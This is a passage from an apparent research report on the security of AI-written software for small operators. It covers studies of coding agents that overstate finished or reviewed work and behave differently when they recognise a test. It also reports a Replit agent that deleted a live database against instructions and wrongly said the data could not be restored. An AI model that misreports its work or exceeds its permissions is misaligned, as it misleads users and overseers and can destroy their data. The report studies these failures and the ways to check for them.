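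People who use agents contribute much less to the code than participants in the earlier trials did. The students in the trial by Sandoval and colleagues wrote most of the code themselves, and most of the secure answers in the trial by Perry and colleagues involved heavy editing. A freelancer who hands a whole feature to an agent adds fewer mistakes but also removes fewer of the agent's. This could well improve security for someone with weak security knowledge, as it may have for the inexperienced developers with paid Gemini, but it could worsen security for an expert. No trial has tested either guess with an agent. Agents also report that the work is finished, and sometimes that it is tested or secure, which gives users a reason for confidence that earlier tools seldom provided.

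It is also becoming difficult to run a trial in which one group works without AI. Jost and colleagues excluded seven people from that group for using AI, and Mousavi and colleagues excluded five participants for breaking the rules, for example by apparently using AI on the task they were meant to do alone. In the pilot by Biolo and colleagues, one student bypassed the assigned assistant by using a model installed on their own computer.

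All of these trials recruited people who could already program. Perry and colleagues screened out anyone who could not read a simple loop. A physiotherapist who uses an agent to build her own booking site would have failed that screening. She would not have written a site without the agent, so there is no unaided site to compare with hers. A useful trial for people like her would compare an agent with a ready-made booking service, or an agent on its ordinary settings with the same agent given security instructions. Someone would then try to read another customer's bookings on each site.

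## What an agent's claim of completion is worth

When a coding agent finishes a task, it writes a short report. It may write that it added the booking form, ran the tests and found no problems. A statement that a task is done, tested or secure is a completion claim. On a team, a reviewer can compare the claim with the changed code. A freelancer who doesn't read the code can only compare it with how the site behaves. A missing access check doesn't show in normal use, so the report may be the freelancer's only information about security.

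A report can be wrong even when the agent did real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer whose server kept producing errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at start-up and reported that they would now exist. After a restart, the same errors came back. The new code had no effect because the routine it called discarded every database command, as each one began with a comment.

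Passing tests doesn't show that the work is complete either. In another case, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests and reported that it was done, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. In a third, an agent reported that a fix was live and the site healthy. The health check was real, but it had tested the version from before the fix. If the fix had been for a security hole in a login page, the freelancer would have believed the hole was closed while it was still open.

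### False claims in 435 reports

Yang and colleagues took one report from each of 435 randomly chosen sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded with command-line agents and agreed to share. They compared each report's claims with the agent's record of commands and results, and called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established. Of these reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

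This doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks failed. The reports averaged nearly six checkable claims each, and the paper's accuracy figures for its detector imply that roughly one claim in five was unfaithful. Some errors were minor, such as one agent's report of 14 items on a to-do list that had 10. Yang and colleagues did not count the claims that concerned security.

To see what kinds of false claim agents make, they studied a separate set of 339, all of which a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%:

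| Category | Example | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | The agent added a dropdown to one form, left the old text boxes elsewhere on the page, and reported that all changes were in place | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | The agent hid most of a code checker's output, then reported a clean result | 45 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause | 42 | 12.4% |
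| Misattributed evidence | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that had closed before the fix existed | 28 | 8.3% |

In 56 of the overstated claims of success, agents treated an intermediate result as proof of something larger. One agent started a plugin in 19 milliseconds using a stand-in for the real program and reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. A freelancer could face a similar security problem if an agent confirmed that the login page rejects a wrong password and then reported that customers' records were protected.

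The proportions include only false claims that somebody caught. Users notice a missing dropdown sooner than a missing permission check, so false claims about security are probably underrepresented.

Sorting out a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of agent time. The median was 5.6 minutes, but one in ten cases took more than 32. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and testing between messages, so the total time was longer.

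### Complaints in 20,574 sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to find and label moments in 20,574 real sessions when a developer objected to something the agent had done, and had people check samples of the results. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately, usually by claiming success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction and misreading the request were more common.

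The 22.58% and 37.24% can't be compared because the first is a share of complaints and the second is a share of reports. The studies also aren't independent. SWE-chat is one of the two collections Tang and colleagues used, and Yang and colleagues started from the complaints Tang and colleagues labelled. Nearly all the SWE-chat responses Tang and colleagues labelled came from Claude models in sessions from early 2026, so neither study shows much about newer models or other companies' agents.

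When the conversation showed how a problem ended, the agent fixed it after the developer objected in 91% of cases and corrected itself in 3%. This is partly a result of the method, because problems the agent corrected before anyone objected would rarely have entered the data. The method also misses every false claim that nobody noticed.

Complaints of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share about inaccurate self-reporting grew. The evidence is weak for Yang and colleagues' claim that this is a growing problem, because the increase was not statistically significant within either editor or command-line sessions. Some of the overall increase in share may reflect the growing use of command-line agents, where such complaints are more common.

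### Security reviews that skipped files

A small operator might reasonably ask an agent to review a whole site for security before launch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do such reviews and report them accurately. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks that each involve reviewing a large set of files. The study ran eight commercial models in their makers' own harnesses and four openly available models in Claude Code.

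One task is a security audit of a billing service with 100 files and 2,253 lines of code. Deng and colleagues' median vibe-coded application also had 100 files, though nearly four times as many lines. The researchers planted four flaws in the service:

- It stored customers' full card numbers and returned them on request.
- Its download links for customer statements never expired.
- It kept sign-in and password-reset links in a log.
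- It stored partners' bank account details without encryption.

In one run, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files, told the user that it had read the full source code, and reported none of the four flaws. Three of them were in files it had not opened. In another run, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna read every line and reported all four. The researchers chose these runs as clear illustrations, but the totals across all five tasks show that the first kind was common:

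| What the agent did | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% |
| Total | 1,140 | 100% |

The test was lenient, counting a file as opened on the basis of a single line unique to it. Length does not excuse the commercial models, because each set of files fit within the amount of text that any of them could hold at once. The security audit needed only 3.5% of the smallest limit.

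Skipping files is not always wrong. A skilled reviewer writing a one-page summary might search for the risky parts and leave the rest. But the prompts asked agents to explain what their review had covered, so an honest answer was easy to give, and agents gave one in 152 runs. In the 409 runs, the agent overclaimed, meaning it reported work that its own record shows it did not do. The 213 runs are less clear-cut. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, truthfully reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 files of a payments service, but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

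Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted flaws, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that opened every file. That ratio should be read cautiously because it pools five different tasks, and the mix could have raised or lowered it. Agents that admitted gaps missed even more, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in a task with errors that were hard to spot. Whether the agent had seen the relevant lines made a much clearer difference. Agents reported 83.2% of flaws when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not seen them all.

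Smyth and colleagues developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and made them large and scattered because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore probably higher than in everyday work. An agent reviewing one new page would presumably make fewer false claims.

### From 32% to at most 47%

Suppose the freelancer's agent reports that it has reviewed every file, and suppose it behaves like the agents in OverclaimBench. Before the agent reports anything, the chance of a full review is 366 in 1,140, or 32%. Of the 774 runs that missed files, 409 (53%) claimed a full review anyway. If every complete run also made the claim, 775 runs would make it, and it would be true in 366 of them:

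366 ÷ (366 + 409) = 47%

An agent's claim of full review raises the chance that the review was complete from about one in three to, at most, just under one in two. The higher figure assumes that every complete run makes the claim, and some don't. When GPT-5.6 Luna found all four flaws in the billing service, it listed the areas it had covered but did not claim to have read every file. If only three-quarters of complete runs made the claim, it would be true 40% of the time. If fewer than 53% did, the claim would be evidence that the review was incomplete.

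The ceiling varies by model. Each of these had 100 runs:

| Model | Opened every file | Falsely claimed a full review | Gap not mentioned | Highest chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 8 | 54 | 69% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 39 | 1 | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 34 | 22 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 36 | 0 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 28 | 46 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 48 | 14 | 34% |
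| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 44 | 31 | 33% |

Grok's 69% is the least dependable figure here. Grok usually didn't mention gaps and seldom claimed a full review, so many of its 18 complete runs may also have made no claim, which would lower the percentage. An admission that work is unfinished is more useful to a freelancer than any of these claims. When Claude Opus 5 told a user that it had not read 113 of the files it was vetting, the user knew exactly what was left to check.

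### Claims on tasks that agents usually finish

An agent's claim of success is much more likely to be true when agents usually succeed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 attempts by eight families of models at simulated customer service tasks, such as changing a flight. The agents succeeded in 8,146 and failed in 1,730. In 616 of the failures, the agent told the customer it had completed the task. Another 361 failures had closing messages that were hard to classify. If every success came with a claim of success, a claim would be true 93% of the time, or 89% if all the unclear messages were also false claims.

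Agents in these tests made false claims in 36% of their failures, compared with 53% of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. This explains only a small part of the difference between 93% and 47%. If the OverclaimBench rate had also been 36%, the ceiling would have risen only from 47% to 57%, because most of the reviews were incomplete. A freelancer can therefore put more trust in a claim about a small, routine change than in a claim about a review of the whole site.

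False success also varied by task. It made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result. If checking explains the difference, agents' claims about a booking form, which the physiotherapist can try herself, would be more reliable than their claims about access rules, which she can't see. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks allowed checking, and it had only 15 false successes.

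### What the makers report about newer models

OverclaimBench did not include the latest models from Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies report improvements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure, because it more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be untrue.

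OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. The flags cover every kind of serious misbehaviour, so the comparison doesn't measure how often Astra overstates its work.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined the internal workings of its newest model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the evidence linked the model's awareness of being tested to a choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can correct the company's figures for it. Agents also still stop early in practice,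 and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for users whose agent stops before the work is done.

### Why agents overstate their work

The most common explanation for false claims of completion is training. AI companies train models partly by scoring their attempts at tasks, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader looks only for a convincing final message, claiming to have read 100 files can score as high as reading them and takes far less work.

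There is some direct evidence that training can produce false assurances of success. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite the case of a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to insert assurances of success into its output. Its scores from an AI judge rose, but its accuracy did not. These examples don't show that training causes the overclaiming in OverclaimBench, and Smyth and colleagues did not test that.

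OpenAI tried to fix the problem by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. When the later GPT-5.6 models missed files in OverclaimBench, 94% of the time they still claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible does not teach a model to admit that it skipped the tedious parts of a task it could have done.

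Smyth and colleagues offer a second training explanation. If the tasks in training were short enough that models always did the work they reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and false claims would appear only on longer jobs. The evidence is mixed. Smyth and colleagues point out that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. But in a second test by Advani, which used much older models, false claims made up 88% of the failures with a stated outcome on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest.

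Some false reports may be honest mistakes, to the extent that "honest" applies to a model. The agent that reported clean code had hidden the part of the checker's output where errors would appear. In an OverclaimBench task on vetting mathematical proofs, models that approved a flawed proof described the flawed step in its correct form, as if they had recognised a familiar argument and stopped checking. Misreading is less likely to explain the run in which Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all.

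Using a more capable model does not by itself make claims of completion reliable. Within both the Claude and GPT families, stronger models were no more likely to be honest about a review they had not finished. They may still finish more reviews, as Sol did compared with Luna.

### Whether false claims change what people publish

Nobody appears to have measured whether a false report leads people to put less secure software online. Yang and colleagues write that the effect of better reports on people's decisions still needs testing. The link between overclaiming and harm to customers is therefore an inference from three separate findings: agents often overstate what they have reviewed, the overstated reviews miss more flaws, and many developers don't always check AI-written code.

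The inference is reasonable, but it could be wrong. In the trial by Mousavi and colleagues, most people believed their insecure code was secure, with or without AI. Some freelancers would publish a site whatever the agent reported, so a false report changes nothing for them. A false report does the most damage to freelancers who would otherwise have paid for a review or tried a few attacks. A trial could measure this by giving people identical code with either an accurate or an overstated report, then recording who publishes the code and who checks it first.

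### Making a claim checkable

Yang and colleagues recommend that agents tie each claim to evidence. A report should name the version it describes, the conditions of the test and the record that supports the claim, and should list anything still unchecked. The agent that tested the plugin could have reported that it started with a stand-in and that nobody had yet tried it in the real program. For the booking site, the freelancer could check common claims like this:

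| Agent's claim | What may be true instead | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The fix is live | The fix exists, but the site still runs the old version | Compare the live version with the latest change |
| All the tests pass | The tests cover only what customers are allowed to do | Log in as one customer and try to open another's booking |
| Every page requires a login | The agent protected the main pages and missed older ones | Open each address while logged out |
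| I reviewed all the code | The agent opened fewer than half the files | Compare the files opened in the agent's log with the full list |

The log is the best evidence for the last claim because the harness records which files the agent opened, regardless of what the agent reports. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the logs without any AI judgement, and a harness could show the same count beside every report. A freelancer can't easily work out coverage of 100 files by hand, so the count would help most as a default feature.

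The freelancer can also tell the agent to divide a review among subagents, helper agents that each do part of the work. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six models. Requiring subagents raised the share of planted flaws that agents reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. By the same calculation as before, the chance that a claim of full review is true rose from at most 55% to at most 81%, mainly because more reviews covered every file. Agents also falsely claimed a full review in a smaller share of unfinished reviews, 50% instead of 61%. But they left the gap unmentioned more often, so the share of unfinished reviews with either problem rose from 81% to 94%.

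Another AI model can check a report against the agent's record. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. A freelancer could ask that question today with a tool that saves the agent's full record.

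Advani's results are much less encouraging. Five AI judges read records of customer service tasks and decided whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, because confident closing messages misled them. Those judges were older models and gave one verdict on each whole task, while FaithDetector checked individual claims. Either difference could explain the gap. Both kinds of checker read only the record, so neither can find a flaw that leaves no sign there.

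An independent test doesn't depend on the record, because someone other than the agent decides what the site must refuse to do and then tries it on the live version. The freelancer can do this for the few rules that matter most, and a second person can read the code for problems that no one thought to test. Both are needed even when an agent truthfully claims a full review, since the agents that opened every file in OverclaimBench still missed about a third of the planted flaws.

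## Incident data: traced vulnerabilities, leaked secrets and breaches

Live software, unlike a researcher's test, can cause harm, either when someone uses a flaw to take or change data or when the software itself destroys data. Nobody keeps a full list of such incidents at small operators with the cause of each, so researchers use public vulnerability notices, scans for leaked keys, accounts of single incidents and surveys of firms. All of these sources would miss most of what could go wrong at the physiotherapist's booking site.

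### Tracing a flaw back to an AI commit

*Vibe Security Radar*, kept by Georgia Tech's security lab SSLab, is a public list of vulnerabilities introduced by AI-written code. One entry describes a flaw in an application called MyTube that let someone who had not logged in gain administrator rights by registering a passkey, a digital key that replaces a password. The entry lists Claude Code as the tool that wrote the flawed code.

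The researchers trace vulnerabilities to AI tools by working backwards through each project's history. They collect advisories, including CVEs, from several public databases and look for the commit that fixed each flaw. Git, the program that most developers use to store a project's history, can show which earlier commit last wrote the lines that the fix replaced. The researchers check that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author or the email address of a bot. They then use a language model to identify the flaw's cause from the fix and assess whether the signed commit introduced it or only touched the same file.

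Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, this process found 78 AI-linked vulnerabilities in 46,831 advisories, and 43 of the 78 were critical or high severity. Most press coverage used the count from four days earlier, which was 74 out of 43,849 according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*.

Tracing works best when a fix replaces a faulty line. The fix for a missing ownership check only adds code, so the version history can be used to identify only the surrounding lines. Broken access control was the most common class of flaw in the audit by Deng and colleagues, so tracing is probably weakest on the flaws that matter most to small operators.

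The tracing can also identify the wrong commit. Georgia Tech SSLab puts the precision of its first screening at about 80%, so roughly one in five of the cases that pass are wrong. An AI agent then investigates the cases that pass more closely. The count is better described as a probable undercount than as the "strict lower bound" the project calls it. A strict lower bound would require every listed case to be correct, and the project warns on its site of possible errors.

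### Why Claude Code leads the list

In March 2026 the researchers traced 35 new vulnerabilities to AI tools, 27 of them to Claude Code. Claude Code may account for most of them because its code is easier to trace, rather than because it is unusually dangerous. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that Claude Code signs its commits, while the suggestions GitHub Copilot makes as a programmer types leave no trace. Claude Code was also growing quickly at the time.

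A study of repairs supports this explanation. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searched GitHub's reviewed advisories for flaws that somebody had fixed with an AI tool, and found direct evidence of one in 448 advisories. In 447 of them the evidence included the commit message. Claude was nearly as dominant among the fixes as among the flaws:

| Tool | Flaws traced to it, March 2026 | Advisories with a fix linked to it |
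|---|---|---|
| Claude | 27 (77%) | 306 (68%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 4 (11%) | 57 (13%) |
| Devin | 2 (6%) | 3 (1%) |
| Cursor | 1 (3%) | 42 (9%) |
| Codex | 0 | 12 (3%) |

The table can't be used to rank the tools by safety. Claude Code is prominent in both lists, as one would expect of a popular tool that marks its contributions. If it stood out mostly for writing bad code, it should be much less prominent among the repairs. The two columns also cover different periods, and the first has only 35 cases, so the smaller differences mean little.

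Subtracting the traced flaws from the fixes would not give a net effect. The data on fixes runs to September 2026 but the data on traced flaws stops in March, and an agent may be fixing a flaw that a human wrote ten years ago.

Some researchers try to recognise AI code without signatures. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) trained a detector to distinguish AI code from human code and applied it to the 1,000 leading GitHub projects and more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs. AI code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. This may partly explain why few CVEs are traced to AI, since a flaw in a test file rarely lets an attacker in. That offers little reassurance to a freelancer whose agent also writes the login page. The method doesn't depend on signatures, but any error by the detector becomes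 an error in the results.

### What 78 is a share of

The researchers could trace a fix for only 24% of the 46,831 advisories, or about 11,200. They linked 78 of these to AI, a share of about 0.7%. Dividing 78 by all 46,831 gives 0.17%, which makes AI code look safer because the total includes advisories that could not have been linked to AI.

Zhao argues that the count must still be far too low. Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub by early 2026, and he told The Register that it was not credible for AI to have caused so few of the vulnerabilities. He is probably right about the undercount, but this argument for it is weaker than it seems. A flaw disclosed in March 2026 may have been in the code since before agents existed. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly report from a company that sells tools for finding leaked keys, puts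 Claude Code's share of public commits across 2025 at only 0.4%. Many public commits also belong to hobby projects that nobody would write an advisory about. The share of vulnerabilities linked to AI would therefore be low even if AI code were exactly as flawed as human code.

Zhao estimates that the true number is five to ten times higher, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. He bases this on projects like OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant built largely by vibe coding. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories, but its developers removed most of the AI signatures, so the researchers could confirm only about 20. If most of the 300 came from AI, the undercount for OpenClaw would be around fifteenfold. A multiplier based on a few heavily vibe-coded projects may not apply to others, which may have removed fewer signatures.

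OpenClaw also makes the trend harder to interpret. New AI-linked cases rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* notes that March alone had more cases than all of 2025, which had about 18. But OpenClaw accounted for about 20 of the first 74 cases. According to GitGuardian, it became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in January, which gave many more people a reason to look for its flaws just as the count began to climb.

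The total number of advisories was also rising. *Agents on the Patch Path* found that GitHub published at most 422 reviewed advisories in any month of 2025, and between 1,366 and 1,704 a month from March to July 2026. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, attributes part of the growth in CVEs to closer scrutiny of open-source projects that few people had examined before. The totals alone therefore don't show whether the increase comes from worse software or better inspection.

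As with other CVE counts, the list would almost never include a client's booking site. A freelancer can learn from it which mistakes agents make in packages that other people install, but not how often a site like the client's gets attacked.

### Fifty-four invented vulnerabilities

Some entries in the CVE catalogue describe flaws that do not exist. In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published details of more than 50 CVEs, many of them in SQLite, a small database program that runs inside phones, browsers and many websites. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated several of them critical, and the software company Red Hat at first gave one the maximum severity of 10.

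Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, checked six of the SQLite entries for JFrog, which sells software security tools. One cited line 3,555 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in the version concerned. Another blamed a function that SQLite's developers added two years after the supposedly vulnerable version. Berger ran the examples that came with the entries, and none caused a crash. A wider review of all 55 advisories from the account found that 54 were fabricated. The other described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details.

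Berger concluded that a language model probably wrote them. Part of the evidence is the result from an AI-text detector, and such detectors make mistakes. The confident references to code that doesn't exist are stronger evidence, because language models often make that kind of error. Nobody has shown who ran the account or why.

The false entries got in because nobody has to prove a flaw exists before it receives a number. *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) explains that MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, and most others who assign numbers to flaws in other people's software rely on the honesty of whoever reports them. Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, told users in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026) that MITRE never contacted the project's developers. MITRE appears to have rejected the whole batch on 31 July, within days of publication,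 which would mean the real bug lost its entry too.

Invented CVEs would hardly affect the Georgia Tech count of AI-linked flaws, because a flaw that doesn't exist has no fix to trace. They would add to the number of advisories scanned, so AI's share would look slightly smaller.

They can waste a small operator's time. A freelancer with automatic alerts switched on might see a critical warning about SQLite and spend an evening on it. Handing the warning to an agent may be worse because, as Berger points out, the agent could change working code while trying to repair a function that doesn't exist. A quick check is to look for the flaw on the software maker's security page and for a link to the commit that fixed it. SQLite's security page listed none of the six entries.

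### Leaked keys in public code

Secrets are easier to count than vulnerabilities, because a scanner can recognise the format of many keys. GitGuardian scanned 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in the previous year. It also found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of public commits overall.

GitGuardian's 3.2% leak rate covers only commits that name Claude Code as co-author. The 1.5% rate is the average for all public commits, including any that people made with other AI tools or with AI tools that left no signature. The two rates are therefore not quite a comparison of AI code with human code, though people often repeat them as one. The percentages also appear to count secrets, not commits. Dividing 28.65 million secrets by 1.94 billion commits gives 1.5%, so a single commit with ten keys in it would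 count ten times.

The yearly figure is also hard to reconcile with the monthly ones. According to GitGuardian, the rate for Claude Code peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 per 1,000 in December, matching the human rate. The yearly average is 32 per 1,000, but an average can't be higher than the highest month. It should be well below the August peak, because more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, at less than half the August rate. GitGuardian must have calculated the two sets of figures differently. Both show more leaks with Claude Code in the middle of the year, but "twice as many" is less certain than the two percentages suggest.

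Commit size could explain the whole difference in leak rates. From April 2025, the average commit made with Claude Code had about twice as many lines as the others, so twice as many secrets per commit would be the same rate per line. By the end of the year, the leak rates had converged. Commits had also become similar in size according to one passage of the report, though another describes Claude Code's as still larger. GitGuardian partly credits Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September. Better models may well have helped, but the shrinking commits would have produced much the same pattern.

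GitGuardian's description of its method mentions no adjustment for commit size, the programmer's experience or the kind of project, all of which probably affect the leak rate. More than half of the people active on public GitHub in 2025 had made their first commit that year, and beginners may be keener on agents and more likely to publish a key. Projects built around AI services also need more keys. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked secrets for such services, 81% more than the year before. An agent could be as careful as any human and still show a higher leak rate because of who uses it and what they build.

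A freelancer whose agent doubles the amount of code they publish will leak more keys even if the rate per line stays the same. Much of the danger comes after the leak, because leaked keys often keep working. When GitGuardian retested secrets that had leaked in 2022 and worked at the time, 64% still worked in January 2026. The owner has to cancel a leaked key and issue a new one, because deleting it from the code leaves it in the project's history. GitGuardian sends people a free email when it finds a key in their public commits, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. Nothing comparable warns the owner of a private project whose key has ended up in visitors' browsers.

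### Data that anyone could read

A leaked key or an open database is an exposure, which becomes theft only if someone takes the data. Nearly all the well-documented cases involving AI-built applications are exposures that researchers found and reported.

The best-known case is CVE-2025-48757, a flaw in sites built with Lovable. In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Matt Palmer describes finding it on 20 March 2025. The sites ran mostly in the visitor's browser and relied on outside services for logins and data, so weak row-level access rules were often customers' only protection. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* reports that more than 170 applications were exposed and that tests retrieved data including names, email addresses, phone numbers, payment status and keys to other services. Superblocks sells its own application builder, so it has a reason to emphasise the flaw.

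Lovable disputes the CVE. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* records the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Replit's chief executive made a similar argument about public applications. Lovable may be right contractually, but some of its customers have never heard of row-level rules and were relying on Lovable to set up the database.

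There is little evidence of harm. The copy of the entry in GCVE (2025), another vulnerability catalogue, includes a June 2025 assessment by the US cyber security agency CISA. CISA listed the state of exploitation as proof of concept, meaning that a public demonstration existed but CISA had no evidence of real attacks. Someone could still have copied data from one of these sites without anybody noticing.

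Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same gap about ten months later, in 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, put it online by himself with AI writing the code. He wrote that he "didn't write one line of code" for it, SecurityBrief UK reports. The security company Wiz investigated the site, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database had no row-level rules, so anyone on the internet could read and change the site's core data. According to Fortune (2026), that data included the keys of 1.5 million agents, thousands of private messages and over 35,000 email addresses.

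The exposure spread beyond Moltbook because some users had sent each other keys for other services, such as OpenAI, in private messages. A stranger who read those messages could have run up charges on accounts with those services. Wiz told Schlicht, who then secured the database.

Deng and colleagues give a third example, which is closer to the physiotherapist's site. One of the live applications they audited, a platform for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information because of broken access control. It also had an injection flaw that would have let an attacker take full control of the server. The paper does not name the provider, and it describes what an attacker could have done, so outsiders cannot tell whether any patient was harmed.

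In each of these cases, a security researcher found the missing safeguard, which is partly why the case was documented. Criminals who find an open database have little reason to tell anyone, so published cases over-represent the ones that ended well.

### An agent that deleted live data

An operator can lose data with no attacker involved. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that it could not be restored.

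Several safeguards that a larger firm would normally have were missing. Replit's agent could write to the live application's database, and the only restraint was an instruction in a chat. The company's chief executive apologised and promised to separate development databases from production ones.

Nobody stole anything, and the harm was mostly a fright and some lost time. The physiotherapist would have fared worse if her agent had wiped the bookings on a Monday morning and she had believed they were gone. The vulnerability counts would not include this case, because the code had no flaw that let a stranger in. A backup that the agent cannot reach would protect a small operator better than a firmer instruction to the agent.

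### When theft is proven

The clearest case of theft in GitGuardian's report, an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, did not depend on AI-written code. Criminals hid malicious code in packages on npm, the main library of JavaScript packages. As soon as somebody installed one, the code ran and collected the secrets on that machine. GitGuardian analysed the data stolen from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked at the time.

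Of those machines, 59% were servers that build and test software automatically, not programmers' own computers. Still, a solo freelancer may keep every client's keys on one laptop, and each working key that was stolen was stored in about eight places on the same machine. An agent that installs packages without asking gives the operator fewer chances to notice a bad one, but nobody has shown that agents made this attack worse.

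Secrets can also leak through the tools themselves. A few days after OpenClaw became popular, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that its users had made public. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and others gave full access to a financial start-up's servers. These too were exposures, and they happened because people published a folder without realizing it contained keys.

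### What breach surveys ask

Surveys ask firms whether something went wrong, not only whether something could, but they aren't necessarily a better guide to harm than individual cases. The UK's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* from DSIT is one of the few that reaches very small firms. In its 2025 edition, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous year, and 85% of those reported phishing. Even an email that fooled nobody can count, so the number of breaches or attacks a firm reports may not reflect how secure its website is.

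The rate was higher among large businesses, at 74%. Large firms are bigger targets, but they also have monitoring and staff to detect attacks, so the lower rate among small firms may partly reflect attacks they missed. Poor logging was common in the applications that Deng and colleagues audited, and an owner without useful logs cannot tell whether a stranger has read the bookings.

The *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the US telecoms company, pools confirmed breaches from investigators, insurers and public bodies. The 2025 edition covers 12,195 breaches. Ransomware, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's data and demand payment, played a part in 88% of the breaches at small and medium-sized firms and 39% of those at larger ones. These figures describe serious harm, which the UK survey mostly does not. But Verizon's small and medium-sized group includes firms with several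 hundred employees, and a freelancer who never calls in an investigator will not be in the data.

Neither publication separates breaches by whether AI wrote the software that failed. Verizon's categories describe the attacker, the method and what the attacker reached, and the UK survey is mainly about a firm's defences and experiences. If AI-written websites were causing more breaches at small firms, the publications might show the rise but not its cause. They also wouldn't show whether AI was preventing breaches, for example by helping owners install updates.

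Surveys could ask breached firms whether an agent wrote their website, but the answers would help only a little. If 60% said yes, that would be alarming if agents had written 20% of all small firms' websites and reassuring if they had written 90%, and nobody knows which is closer. Even if the overall share were known, firms that use agents may be newer and busier, or may handle different data, which could affect how often they are breached. The survey would also have to ask how the attacker got in, and many owners never find out.

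## AI as a security reviewer for small operators

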